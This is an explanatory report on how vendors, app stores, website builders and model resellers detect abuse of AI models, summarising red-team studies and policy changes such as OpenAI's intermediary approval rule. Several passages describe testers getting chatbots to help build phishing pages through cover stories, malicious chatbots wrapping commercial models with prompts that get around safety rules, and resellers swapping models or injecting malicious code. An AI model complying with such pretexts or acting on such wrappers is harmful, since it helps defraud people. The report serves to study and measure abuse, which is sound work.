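A vendor can estimate how many abusers it misses by checking a random sample of the accounts it hasn't banned. Suppose App B's staff review 5,000 such accounts and find 20 abusers, or 0.4%. This suggests that the app has missed about 20,000 abusers among its five million users and catches roughly 2.4% of all abusers. Because the sample is so small, the number missed could easily be anywhere from 12,000 to 31,000, but even at the low end, B would be catching fewer than one abuser in twenty.

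Reviewing the sample at ten minutes an account would take one person about five months, and that person would have to read the private conversations of 4,980 people who had done nothing wrong. A small vendor could check 500 accounts instead, but it would expect to find only two abusers, too few for a useful estimate.

Vendors whose users publish their work have a cheaper way to estimate how much abuse they miss, using an outsider's findings. Suppose a website builder takes down 400 phishing pages in a month, and a security firm searching separately finds 50 on the same service, ten of which the builder had already caught. The builder probably catches about a fifth of all such pages, so there were about 2,000 in total. This method is likely to overstate the share the builder catches, because crude pages are easier for both of them to find. Lovable did something similar with Proofpoint's findings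 in 2025.

NCMEC's figures include a real example of a second count. Between 2023 and 2025, its staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos in CyberTipline reports as AI-generated. Companies had labelled only about 11,000 that way, 7% as many. The gap shows that companies rarely recognise or label AI-made images, even among files already reported to NCMEC. The figures don't measure material that companies never reported, and many of these companies are social networks that had no part in making the images.

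eSafety asked the four companion apps for the error rates of their detection tools, which would have helped outsiders judge how much the tools missed. Chub AI said it had none. Nomi had once recorded some but had stopped, and Chai rated its tools' error rates only as high, medium or low. Character.AI said it used other measures, including precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, the share of abuse that a tool catches. Recall is the figure missing from almost every count of bans and reports, but eSafety's published summary doesn't include Character.AI's result.

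## What have outside tests and abuse investigations found?

Academics and security firms test what a vendor's product will help users do and look for abuse already in circulation. Their best evidence of whether the vendor was monitoring for abuse is usually how it responds when they report their findings.

### Custom chatbots in OpenAI's store

OpenAI's GPT Store offers custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that differ from the original only in their instructions, uploaded files and connections to other services. OpenAI reviews each one before listing it, then runs it on its own site. The makers are very small vendors, and OpenAI can monitor them much better than it can monitor a company that rents the model through the API.

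In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) tested how well these chatbots followed three of OpenAI's rules at the time. The rules prohibited academic dishonesty, compromising other people's privacy, and chatbots dedicated to romantic companionship. The researchers searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework", found 821 chatbots and completed their tests on 782.

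OpenAI's GPT-4o read each chatbot's description and wrote five direct requests inviting the chatbot to break the relevant rule. GPT-4o then judged the answers against the researchers' more detailed version of the rule. A chatbot failed if any of its five answers broke the rule.

By this standard 459 chatbots failed, or 58.7%. The rate was 98.0% for romance, about two-thirds for academic work and 7.4% for cybersecurity.

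The automated judge seems reliable for direct requests, since it agreed with a human on 39 of 40 sample answers. The researchers also tried requests disguised as fiction or role-play, but left them out of the main test after three human reviewers agreed on those answers little more often than chance. A vendor automating its own checks would face the same difficulty, because software can't reliably apply a rule that people interpret differently.

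The 58.7% figure does not describe the whole store, because the researchers deliberately searched for chatbots likely to break the rules. Their pass mark was also strict. A chatbot that gives a bad answer one time in six has about a 60% chance of failing a five-question test. But the researchers asked only simple, single questions, and some chatbots that passed might have misbehaved in a longer conversation.

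Rodriguez and colleagues put the same questions to ordinary ChatGPT to find out what the chatbots' makers had contributed. They managed this for 688 of the chatbots. The table shows the results with GPT-4, and the GPT-4o results were almost identical.

| | GPT-4 alone failed | GPT-4 alone passed |
|---|---|---|
| Custom chatbot failed | 348 | 34 |
| Custom chatbot passed | 14 | 292 |

GPT-4 on its own also failed in 91% of the cases where the custom chatbot failed. The researchers conclude that most violations come from the underlying model and that customisation tends to amplify them.

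This is convincing for academic work. One of the most popular chatbots tested was advertised for searching and summarising documents, but it wrote a complete university essay on request, a use its maker had probably never considered.

The conclusion is less convincing for romance. OpenAI's rule was against chatbots *dedicated* to romantic companionship, so a chatbot sold as a girlfriend broke it regardless of what it said, while ordinary ChatGPT did not break it by playing along with an affectionate message. The maker was responsible for the chatbot's purpose, and a reviewer could have noticed it from the name. Some romantic chatbots also linked to outside services that advertised similar products, which GPT-4 never did by itself.

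The researchers emailed their evidence to OpenAI. Five days later, OpenAI expressed interest and asked them to report each chatbot separately through a public form, which the researchers considered unfeasible. Two weeks after that, seven of the chatbots had disappeared from the store.

Cost does not explain such a small response. The whole test cost $10.06 in model fees, or just over one cent per chatbot. The researchers estimate that five minutes of a human reviewer's time costs about $1.25, so reviewing all 459 failures would have cost less than $600. Popularity made almost no difference to how often chatbots complied. The most-used chatbots would probably have performed better if OpenAI had been checking them more carefully.

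Outsiders can't easily test a whole store. *Do No Harm?* (2026) reports 6,233 medical chatbots in the same store. OpenAI limited the researchers to about 100 prompts every three hours, so testing every chatbot would have taken over a year. They instead sampled 1,500: the 1,000 with the most conversations, 250 from the middle of that ranking and 250 from the bottom. OpenAI sets those limits, so it would not have to follow them in its own checks.

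### Tests of website builders

In April 2025, the security company Guardio compared Lovable, the website builder in the fake UPS case, with ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude (Guardio Labs, *VibeScamming*, 2025). Testers used free accounts and followed the same script with all three, posing as an unskilled criminal who wanted to send text messages linking to a fake Microsoft login page. When a product refused, they tried again with various cover stories. They gave points for each kind of help, and more points for more usable results.

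ChatGPT and Claude both refused the opening request but supplied code after the testers claimed a professional reason. Each scored 25 out of 50 for this stage, where a higher score means more help for the criminal. Lovable, which scored 50, immediately built a convincing page and put it online at a free address that resembled Microsoft's.

The products still differed widely in later stages. ChatGPT would not copy the real login page, Claude produced a passable imitation, and Lovable produced a nearly identical one. Lovable declined to store stolen passwords but agreed when the testers asked again later. It also added a page for viewing the passwords, which the testers had not requested.

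Guardio describes all three products as models, but Lovable is a website builder with a model inside it. The testers did not run the script on that model alone, so it is unclear from their results how much of Lovable's compliance came from the model and how much from Lovable's own instructions. The hosting is easier to attribute to Lovable itself, because Lovable put its page online automatically and neither chatbot did. Lovable could have compared the new address with a list of well-known brands.

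Models also differ in what they allow before a vendor adds its own safeguards. Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam* tested six developers' own chatbots by requesting emails that would defraud older people. Grok wrote one and warned that it should not be used in the real world. The other five mostly refused when the request made the fraud explicit. If a vendor relies on its model to refuse such requests, its protection therefore depends on which model it uses.

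To separate the vendor's contribution from the model's, a tester would need to test the same version of the model with and without the product around it. This is difficult even with a developer's own product. An audit by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) found that the ChatGPT app behaved more safely than OpenAI's API, but the app used a different version of the model, so the auditors could not tell whether the app or the model version made the difference. The cause was clearer for Meta AI, because its app blocked harmful requests before they reached the model.

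A companion app's result can also depend on which character the user chooses, so a single grade for the whole app would hide that effect. Safe Space Alliance's *Conversational AI Agent Safety Rating (CAASR) Report 2025* (2025) graded conversational products on 20 measures, including violence, misinformation and privacy. The best, ChatKids, met 68% of the requirements and got a D+. A Kindroid character called "The rebellious maverick" scored worst.

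SC Media reported that Guardio created a malicious site on Lovable without any warning, after Lovable had added its checks in July 2025. The two companies later became partners, and Guardio now says it scans every site built on Lovable. The partnership does not undermine the test result, but Guardio would no longer be an independent judge of Lovable's safety.

Other builders have done little better. In July 2025, Okta (2025), which sells login software, found criminals using Vercel's v0 tool to copy companies' sign-in pages, and Okta's own researchers managed to do the same. More recently, staff at the security firm Netcraft made working imitations of a postal service's page and a streaming service's page, both of which could store any passwords that visitors typed in (*How the Rise of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Introduced a New Phishing Shortcut*).

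Netcraft never published its two pages, so its test shows that the builders' prompt filters failed, but not whether a later scan would have found the finished sites. Ethical testers tend to stop before publishing because a fake page could harm real people, but publication is when a website builder has the best chance of catching such a page.

### Phishing pages in circulation

In *VibeScams*, Rubín, Kramár and Zíka (2025) examined 40 AI website builders for the antivirus company Gen Digital. In the first eight months of 2025, the company blocked about 140,000 malicious sites made with these builders, or roughly 580 a day. Nearly half imitated familiar login pages, and about a quarter involved cryptocurrency.

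Lovable reported in *Lovable is where vibe coding meets security* (Andriushchenko, 2025) that its automated system blocked about 1,000 projects a day for breaking its rules, and that its staff had removed over 300 sites in two weeks.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rubín and colleagues | Malicious sites from 40 builders, blocked for Gen Digital's customers | About 140,000, January to August 2025 |
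| Proofpoint | Lovable links detected as threats in email | Tens of thousands a month from February 2025 |
| Netcraft | Reports to one unnamed builder | Under 250 in January 2025, over 4,000 in October 2025 |
| Netcraft | Attacks using AI tools on another unnamed platform | About 10 a month a year earlier, over 1,500 in March 2026 |
| Andriushchenko | Projects that Lovable blocked | About 1,000 a day, August 2025 |
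| Andriushchenko | Sites that Lovable's staff removed | Over 300 in two weeks, August 2025 |

Netcraft's figures show a sixteenfold rise in nine months at the first builder. But the number of honest customers may also have risen quickly, and people may have become better at reporting these pages.

It is also hard to tell which pages were made with AI. The malicious addresses that Rubín and colleagues list include some at Webflow, Squarespace and Odoo, where customers can also build sites without AI, so their total may include hand-designed pages. It would also miss pages that criminals made with AI and then moved to another host. Luke Wood of Netcraft says that identifying AI-generated sites is "not an exact science", although some can be identified by leftover text from the model, including warnings about phishing.

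The firms also draw on different data. Gen Digital's figure comes from sites it blocked for its own users, while Proofpoint's comes from email and so leaves out links sent by text message. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that website generators made up 40.4% of the AI services misused for phishing, ahead of writing assistants at 29.6% and chatbots at 10.5%. Part of that lead may be because website generators are easier to identify, since a free page usually has the builder's name in its address, while an email rarely shows which chatbot wrote it.

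The largest campaign Proofpoint describes also shows a weakness in scanning finished pages. In February 2025 criminals sent hundreds of thousands of messages with Lovable links, affecting more than 5,000 organisations. The Lovable page contained only a simple puzzle of the kind websites use to block automated visitors. Solving it led to a fake Microsoft login page hosted elsewhere. Trend Micro found similar pages on Lovable, Netlify and Vercel, and warned that automated scanners often detect only the puzzle. A scan for copied logos or password fields would find nothing wrong with such a page, so the vendor also has to check where the page sends people.

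#### How quickly vendors remove them

Lovable says in its *Phishing/Fraud Report* that its standard is to act within 24 hours of confirming a violation, with priority for active phishing. Netcraft, which gets fraudulent sites removed for its clients, says its median takedown time is 33 minutes. That figure is not specific to AI website builders, and the two companies may start counting at different points.

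Neither figure includes the time before somebody notices the page. Suppose a criminal publishes a page at 9 a.m. and emails thousands of people at 10 a.m., and the first report comes at 3 p.m. If the page comes down 33 minutes later, it will have been online for more than six and a half hours, including the period when most recipients were reading their email. Finding the page earlier would help more than removing it slightly faster.

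Rubín and colleagues contacted the 12 website builders with the most malicious sites and thanked several, including Lovable, Webflow and Softr, for reacting quickly. This is good evidence that those vendors act on reports from a well-known security company, but much weaker evidence of how much abuse they find on their own or how they treat a report from an ordinary victim. Malwarebytes' *Criminals are using AI website builders to clone major brands* (2026) is more critical. It describes moderation that either fails quietly or begins only after someone complains, and some builders that let people publish without confirming an email address.

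Lovable's figures suggest that it does more than wait for complaints. If its system blocked 1,000 projects a day, it would have blocked about 14,000 in the two weeks when staff removed 300 sites, or about 47 for each removal. That could mean the automated checks stop nearly everything, or that staff find only a few of the pages that get past them. On an undated page, *Enterprise Grade Security for Everyone*, Lovable says it prevents 10,000 malicious prompts a day. This cannot be compared with the 1,000 projects a day, because a single project can involve many prompts.

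If one vendor improves its abuse monitoring, criminals can still use many others. In June 2026, the security company Kaspersky found attackers using Tencent's EdgeOne Pages to target corporate email users (Davison, 2026, *Corporate phishing technique uses popular AI web development platform*). Kaspersky had earlier described similar attacks that used Google services and the app builder Bubble. It is unclear whether the same people moved between these services.

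Criminals can also use free website builders instead of renting ready-made phishing kits. Netcraft points out that criminals who rent a kit pay a monthly fee, which leaves a trail for investigators. A free account opened with a throwaway email address leaves much less of a trail.

### Criminals as vendors

Some vendors are criminals who sell AI tools to other criminals. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) carried out the first systematic study of these businesses, using data from 2023. The title is their abbreviation for malicious LLM (large language model) applications. They looked for tools that would write malicious software, phishing emails or scam websites.

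The researchers collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums. Only 25 advertised tools of this kind, from 14 services. The researchers obtained nine of the services, two as free samples and seven by paying. Three other sellers, including WormGPT, took their money and sent nothing. WormGPT received about $28,000 in cryptocurrency in two months, though some of that may have come from other buyers who also got nothing.

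Several services with menacing names used ordinary commercial models. BadGPT and XXXGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and XXXGPT used prompts designed to get around the model's safety rules. Evil-GPT and WolfGPT used older OpenAI models. FreedomGPT appeared to use a version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 altered to remove its restrictions.

Lin and colleagues also found 198 malicious chatbots openly available on Poe (125) and FlowGPT (73), platforms where people can build chatbots on other companies' models and share them. The researchers searched for suspicious keywords, used software to flag worrying descriptions, and sent each flagged chatbot a set of malicious requests. They counted only chatbots that produced usable results. Nearly all of the 198 could write malicious code, 80 could write phishing emails, and 31 could produce phishing pages.

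The malicious chatbots on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, while 100 ordinary chatbots that the researchers picked from its main page averaged about 3,800. FlowGPT displayed these figures, so its staff could have found the malicious chatbots by searching for keywords and sorting by popularity.

The researchers reported their findings to both platforms and to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Poe asked for the names of the chatbots, and FlowGPT did not reply. In March 2024, four or five months after the reports, 87 of the 125 chatbots on Poe (70%) and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT (86%) were still available. The larger drop on Poe fits with its having responded, but Lin and colleagues found no clear evidence that their reports led to any of the removals. A demonstration version of XXXGPT stayed on Poe throughout the eight months they watched it.

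By then, five of the nine services the researchers had obtained no longer worked. Two had lost their websites, and the other three stopped working because OpenAI retired the old models they depended on. That routine product change ended more of the services than any enforcement the researchers identified.

The models in the study are long out of date, and the sample includes only services that advertised where the researchers looked. The case still shows a limit of safety identifiers, which help a developer single out one bad user of an honest vendor. If the vendor itself is criminal, the developer has to close the whole account and can't expect the vendor to help it detect the abuse. If that vendor works through a platform such as Poe, its traffic may reach the developer mixed with that of thousands of legitimate chatbots.

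### "Nudify" services and image tools

Nudify services turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes. When the person in the photo has not consented, the customer is paying for the abuse itself, so the vendor has no reason to look for it. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of 20 popular nudify websites. Many targeted women, and they offered to show people undressed or in sexual positions. Studying such sites can show what they sell and how they make money, but not how many people they harm.

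Researchers can learn more about the victims from public forums. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examines a board on the website 4chan where people ask others to make sexual images. The researchers used one detector to find fully AI-generated images and another for photographs in which only parts of the body had been altered. They found that 55.78% of the people shown, and 60.26% of those shown in videos, were not celebrities.

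Some vendors block famous faces or voices, as ElevenLabs does with public figures. A perfect block on celebrities would have left more than half of the victims on this board unprotected. That share may differ among people who use nudify apps themselves instead of asking strangers for help, and they may be even more likely to target someone they know.

General image platforms can also supply the tools. According to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025) found many models for making non-consensual images of people on platforms such as Hugging Face and Civitai. Civitai's Safety by Design commitments cover only child sexual abuse, so Civitai could meet them and still host models that people use to make fake nudes of adults.

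Private use is the hardest part to measure, since forums contain only what people were willing to post. When an image generator or role-play app accidentally exposes its database, outsiders can see what users requested when they expected no audience. These records contain real requests rather than artificial test questions, but they are a poor guide to the whole industry. Companies that failed to secure their data may well have been just as careless about monitoring. More careful companies rarely have their logs exposed, and they may also attract fewer abusers.

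Victims could tell vendors about images that detectors missed. But *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* cites a 2026 study of people who had reported intimate images of themselves to online platforms. The study found that the reporting processes were often opaque, hostile and ineffective. Someone who finds a fake nude on a social network also has no obvious way of knowing which app produced it, so even a vendor with a good complaints form may never receive the complaint.

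## What happens when the vendor's product is access to the model itself?

An access intermediary sells little besides a connection to the model. Poe, where Lin and colleagues found 125 malicious chatbots, at least puts a chatbot between its customers and the model. One kind of intermediary, a router, decides which company's machines handle each request. Another, a gateway, gives an organisation a single point through which all its software reaches AI models, with spending limits and records of use. A third, a reseller, buys access in its own name and sells it on. One firm may do all three.

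### Why customers use them

OpenRouter advertises more than 500 models from over 80 providers, and says it has more than ten million users. Customers buy credit that they can spend on any model, and if one provider breaks down, OpenRouter sends the request to another. Cloudflare's *AI Gateway now gives you access to your favorite AI models* describes a similar service that offers over 350 models from six providers and charges for them on the customer's ordinary Cloudflare bill. Both services let a programmer compare models from several providers without opening an account with each one.

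OpenRouter's customers pay slightly more than they would pay the model developers directly, in return for convenience. OpenRouter charges the developers' own prices and adds a 5.5% fee when customers buy credit, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese commentary on OpenAI's new rules for intermediaries.

Many of the customers are vendors themselves. OpenRouter says that more than 250,000 apps use it. One is Olly, an AI assistant that people message through Apple's iMessage. Its creator reports that Olly has handled over 18 million messages, about a third of them on open-weight models accessed through OpenRouter (Moustafa, 2026, *So you want to use OpenRouter?*).

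### One account, half a million users

A router that buys from OpenAI sends its own API key with every request, so its customers look to OpenAI like one very large customer. Suppose a router supplies 1,000 apps with 500 users each, and one of those half a million people is using a chatbot to write malware. OpenAI's options depend on which identifying codes it receives with the requests.

| What the router sends with each request | The least OpenAI can cut off | People affected |
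|---|---|---|
| Its own key only | The router | 500,000 |
| A code for each app | One app | 500 |
| A code for each of the apps' users | One user | 1 |

The last row requires two firms to cooperate. The app has to create a safety identifier for each user, and the router has to forward it unchanged.

Routers can also spread evidence of misuse across several companies. OpenRouter, for example, can send one person's requests for the same Claude model to Anthropic, Google or Amazon. The router handles all of these requests, as well as any that the person sends through it to other developers' models. If it monitors for abuse, it is therefore better placed than any developer to notice someone who spreads misuse across several models.

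The vendor may know little about who a customer is. OpenRouter lets people sign up with a Google account, a GitHub account or a MetaMask cryptocurrency wallet. Anyone can create a new wallet in minutes without giving a name. A later check, such as one on a payment card, could still identify some of these customers.

### The unlicensed trade

OpenAI and Anthropic do not allow people in China to use their models, but other companies sell access there anyway. Feldman's *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an office building in Beijing where about six tenants sell access to models including Claude and ChatGPT. Resellers like these advertise openly on sites such as GitHub and Taobao, take payment in yuan, and forward their customers' requests through accounts registered abroad.

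Some resellers get their access from wholesalers. Huxiu describes "account pools", large collections of accounts that mostly come from theft, leaks or subscriptions bought during promotions. It puts the price of pooled access at 5% to 30% of the official rate but gives no source for that range. At those prices, $100 worth of use would cost $5 to $30, compared with $105.50 at OpenRouter.

Stolen accounts make enforcement harder. If Anthropic traces malware requests to an account in a reseller's pool, the registered owner may be a theft victim who has never heard of the reseller. Closing the account removes it from the pool, but the person who wrote the requests moves to another one, perhaps without noticing.

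The reseller can also endanger its own customers, because it handles everything they send and receive. According to Huxiu's summary, the study *Your Agent Is Mine* tested 28 paid resellers and 400 free ones. Nine of the 428 inserted malicious code into the answers they passed back. Seventeen tried to use Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency. These were a small minority, but a developer could hardly rely on such firms to monitor customers for abuse.

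### An audit of resellers

The most detailed evidence about this market comes from *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which studied "shadow APIs". These services sell access to well-known models in places where the developers don't offer it, use their own credentials, and don't disclose where they get the access. This definition excludes OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure, which document their sources.

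To find the services, the researchers started with papers from two major AI conferences in 2024. Among the 2,113 papers with public code, they found 92 projects that used a language model through an API, and 21 of those used a shadow API. They then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same services, and repeated this until they found no new services. They ended with 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals.

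Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where the official services are restricted. The sample starts from research papers, so it can't show how many of the resellers' other customers are criminals, but a developer that cuts off a reseller will also cut off people doing ordinary academic work.

Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Eleven used OneAPI or a program derived from it. This free software manages keys and redistributes access, so new resellers don't have to write their own. Four services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

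#### Did customers get the model they paid for?

Zhang and colleagues tested three popular services in depth. They put the same questions to eight models at each service and to the developers' official versions, and ran each test three times. The worst results came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions from the US medical licensing exam. The official version answered 83.82% correctly, while the resellers' versions got about 37%, with the largest gap at 47.21 percentage points. On mathematics and science questions, the services varied widely: one was only 2.64 points worse than the official versions on average, and another was 9.81 points worse.

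The researchers also tested whether the models were genuine by "fingerprinting" them: asking a fixed set of questions and comparing the answers with those of known models. Of the 24 combinations of service and model, 11 (46%) matched the wrong model. Another three matched the right model, but less closely than they should have.

The method seems accurate enough to support the overall finding. When the researchers tested it on models they controlled, it wrongly flagged 3% of the genuine ones and missed 5% of the substitutes. At the 3% rate, 24 genuine models would produce less than one false alarm on average. However, not all of the 11 failures are evidence of fraud.

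| What the model resembled | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another developer's model | 4 | GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model |
| A newer or larger model from the same developer | 4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash resembled Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| An older or less capable model from the same developer | 3 | DeepSeek's reasoning model resembled its ordinary chat model |

A dishonest vendor would profit from selling a small free model as GPT-5, but has little reason to supply a better model than the customer ordered. Some of the failures in the second row may be labelling mistakes, or the test may have confused two closely related models. Zhang and colleagues say that a matching fingerprint supports, but does not prove, a conclusion about the model's identity.

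The largest performance gap is also not clearly linked to substitution, because the fingerprint test correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services. Each service's answers agreed with the official version's at almost the same rate, just under 50%, possibly because the services share a supplier or setting. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

Performance can vary even when nobody is hiding anything. Moustafa compares the companies that host the same open-weight DeepSeek model for OpenRouter. DeepSeek's own service scored 90% on a test of scientific knowledge and 81% on a test of using software tools, while DigitalOcean's scored 75% and 58%.

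Models accessed through resellers were not consistently more likely to help with harmful requests than those accessed directly from the developer. In one test that disguised such requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. In another, GPT-5 mini scored 0.04 through one reseller and 0.02 through OpenAI, but both scores are close to zero.

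The audit did not examine whether the resellers looked for abuse, but substitution affects monitoring because a developer never receives the requests that a reseller diverts to another model. Suppose the vendor of a companion app buys "GPT-5" from a reseller that secretly supplies a small open-weight model. OpenAI's classifiers won't check the app's conversations, but the vendor may believe that they do.

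### OpenAI's approval rule

OpenAI announced an approval requirement for intermediaries on 21 October 2026 in *Broad access through consistent standards*. The requirement took effect on 20 November and covers services that let third parties "directly access OpenAI models", but not applications that only use a model to power their features.

The announcement divides OpenAI's safeguards into two layers, according to Huxiu. The first is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. The second is the systems and people around the model, including those who investigate abuse. A router's customers always get the first layer if they get the genuine model, but they get the full second layer only if the router does some of that work itself.

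Approved partners therefore have duties that ordinary vendors don't. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that they must have protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, deal with any concerns, and align enforcement across their services.

Accounts differ on what the enforcement duty requires. Eastmoney's *OpenAI更新使用政策，模型路由器、AI网关提供访问权限前需经审批* (2026), a short Chinese news item, says only that partners must coordinate enforcement. Huxiu takes this to mean that a user banned by one intermediary must also be refused by the others. If Huxiu is right, the rule would address an abuser who spreads requests over 20 vendors to stay below each one's limit. But the intermediaries would need a shared way to recognise that person, and OpenAI's published policy doesn't provide one. If partners only have to be consistent across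 their own products, the abuser can switch to another router.

The policy also contains no criteria for approval and no deadline for a decision. According to Huxiu, OpenAI has promised to base enforcement on documented behaviour and risk, and to reconsider restrictions when a company's conduct or safeguards improve, but has not explained how this will work.

#### Who can comply?

Justin Sun, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Tron, launched the intermediary b.ai in May 2026, and it had more than two million users by early July. It offers blockchain logins and anonymous payment, which Huxiu considers incompatible with investigating abuse. Huxiu predicts that b.ai will have to change substantially or give up OpenAI's models.

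OpenAI could still block an anonymous customer's wallet if b.ai derived a safety identifier from it, though the customer could open another. OpenRouter also accepts cryptocurrency wallets and would have the same difficulty with those users, although Huxiu thinks it has the best chance of approval. OpenRouter says it handles 300 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) a month, or about ten trillion a day, which is more than 500 times b.ai's reported peak.

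Resellers in the unlicensed trade are unlikely to apply for approval. Zhang and colleagues note that developers' terms already prohibited reselling API keys, and that OpenAI had warned it might suspend accounts for reselling access from unsupported countries. The new rule adds to the terms these sellers already violate. It does simplify enforcement, because OpenAI can close a reseller's account for lacking approval without first proving that a customer misused the model, but OpenAI still has to discover that the account belongs to a reseller.

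### Anthropic's limits on who may use Claude

Anthropic's newest restriction is based on a customer's location and ownership. A usage policy update, announced on 8 October 2026 and in force since 12 November, bars the use of Claude in regions that Anthropic does not support. It also bars organisations that are incorporated or headquartered in those regions, or that are controlled or majority-owned by people or companies there, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). Anthropic called the update a clarification of its existing policy.

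Ownership is much harder to check than location. Suppose a design studio works entirely in London, but a company in an unsupported region owns 60% of it. The studio's IP address, payment card and prompts would all look ordinary. An intermediary would need company records to discover who owns the studio, and it wouldn't get them from a sign-up page that asks only for a GitHub account.

The rule also does little about most of the abuse described so far, because it depends on a customer's location and ownership. It would allow a fraudster in London with no foreign owner but exclude a hospital in an unsupported region. It may be reasonable for keeping powerful models from particular governments or competitors, but the intermediary would still have to look for phishing and malware separately. OpenAI's approval duties are more relevant to such abuse, because they cover what an intermediary does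 after it discovers misuse.

### Safety, copying or control of the market?

OpenAI presents its rule as a way to keep safeguards consistent wherever people reach its models. The duties to investigate and enforce support this explanation, but the exemption for applications fits it less well. A companion app with a million users can launch without approval, while a gateway with 50 customers needs it, even though the app may do more harm. OpenAI could reply that an application usually narrows what people can do with a model, and that reviewing every application would bring back the delays it ended in 2022.

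The same policy revision bans customers from using OpenAI's models or outputs to help train substitutes for them, including by writing training tasks or scoring another model's answers. A company that collects millions of answers for training is harder to notice among a router's other customers than under its own API key, so intermediaries are an obvious place to look for this. OpenAI also gives a safety reason for the ban, which is that a copied model can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. The ban protects OpenAI's business too, and the two motives are hard to separate.

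Huxiu emphasises money and control. Pooled accounts undercut OpenAI's prices, and routers let customers switch easily to Claude or Gemini. In Huxiu's view, OpenAI prefers to control the intermediaries because they reach customers it can't easily serve, take on small and risky accounts, and can watch for copying. Approval could also protect the large routers from new competitors. Huxiu admits that part of this is speculation, and its evidence is mostly about what OpenAI stands to gain.

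The safety and copying explanations are better supported, since both appear in OpenAI's own rules. But whatever its motive, the rule gives OpenAI power over its distributors. OpenAI can now decide whether a company that sells rivals' models may also sell OpenAI's, without publishing the standard it applies. Its pattern of decisions will be better evidence of its motive than the announcement. The safety explanation will look stronger if OpenAI approves routers that send a lot of business to competitors and refuses those that ignore abuse. It will look weaker if OpenAI refuses well-run routers that compete on price.

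### Two products near the line

The rule depends on whether a vendor sells an application or direct access to a model. The distinction is clear for a website builder and for OpenRouter, but less clear for Workato, which sells software for automating office work and also offers a gateway to models. Its *Model Gateway* stores a customer's connections to OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers, and issues separate access keys so that use can be recorded for each team or application.

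If a company issues those keys only to its own staff and pays OpenAI through its own account, it is hard to point to a third party who gains access. That may change if the company gives a key to a contractor, a subsidiary or a paying client, even though the software stays the same. Zhang and colleagues distinguish resellers from gateways that use the customer's own credentials. OpenAI's policy doesn't mention this distinction.

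Olly raises the opposite problem. It looks like an application and doesn't give its users keys, but a general assistant's main feature is that people can ask the model almost anything. Suppose a similar assistant ran on GPT-6, let users choose between several models, and added almost no instructions of its own. Its users would have nearly the same access as a router's customers, but through a messaging app.

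OpenAI could treat a product as model access if customers can connect their own software to the model. Workato's gateway would count as access under that test, and Olly would not. The test is easy to apply, but a reseller that failed OpenAI's review could put a chat window in front of the same models and call the product an application. The usage policies would still apply to the product, but it could launch without OpenAI's approval.

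## Who is legally responsible when a vendor's tool is abused?

OpenAI's approval rule binds companies that accept its terms, but someone who loses money to a scam that uses a cloned voice has usually not agreed to any terms. Laws that apply regardless of the firms' contracts with each other determine whether that person can recover the money and whether a regulator can punish the vendor. The European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia have rules about particular harms and products, but none has a general law requiring every vendor of an AI tool to look for abuse.

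### Roles under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, the Act applies to providers selling into the EU wherever they are established. It defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under their own name or trademark.

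A vendor that sells a chatbot under its own brand is usually a provider, even though another company trained the model. The Act's term for such a vendor is "downstream provider". A deployer is someone who uses an AI system in their work, such as a dental clinic that puts the vendor's chatbot on its website. Calling vendors "deployers" can give the false impression that they have only a user's duties.

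| Position in the chain | Usual role under the AI Act | Main duties in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Give vendors technical documentation; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce serious risks |
| Vendor | Provider of an AI system | Disclose that a chatbot is an AI, mark generated content, obey the bans |
| Business using the vendor's tool | Deployer | Label deepfakes, obey the bans |
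| Private person using it at home | None | None under the Act, though criminal law still applies |

A vendor that retrains a model heavily can also become the provider of a new model. The European Commission's guidelines set the threshold at about a third of the computing power used to train the original, and few vendors will come close to that level.

Under Article 25, a company takes over a provider's duties if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A high-risk system is one used in a sensitive area such as hiring, credit or education. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) gives the example of an employer using Microsoft's Copilot. If recruiters use it to summarise CVs, the employer remains a deployer. If they use it to build an agent that scores and shortlists candidates,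 the employer may become a provider.

The original provider must then help the new provider with documentation and technical access. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying, for example in its terms, that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Most of the Act's monitoring duties apply only to high-risk systems. Providers of these systems must keep logs, track performance after sale and report serious incidents, while deployers must monitor how the systems operate. These duties mainly concern whether the system works safely, although the provider's risk assessment must also cover reasonably foreseeable misuse. Website builders and voice tools generally fall outside the high-risk categories, but a companion app that infers emotions from a user's voice might qualify because the categories include emotion recognition.

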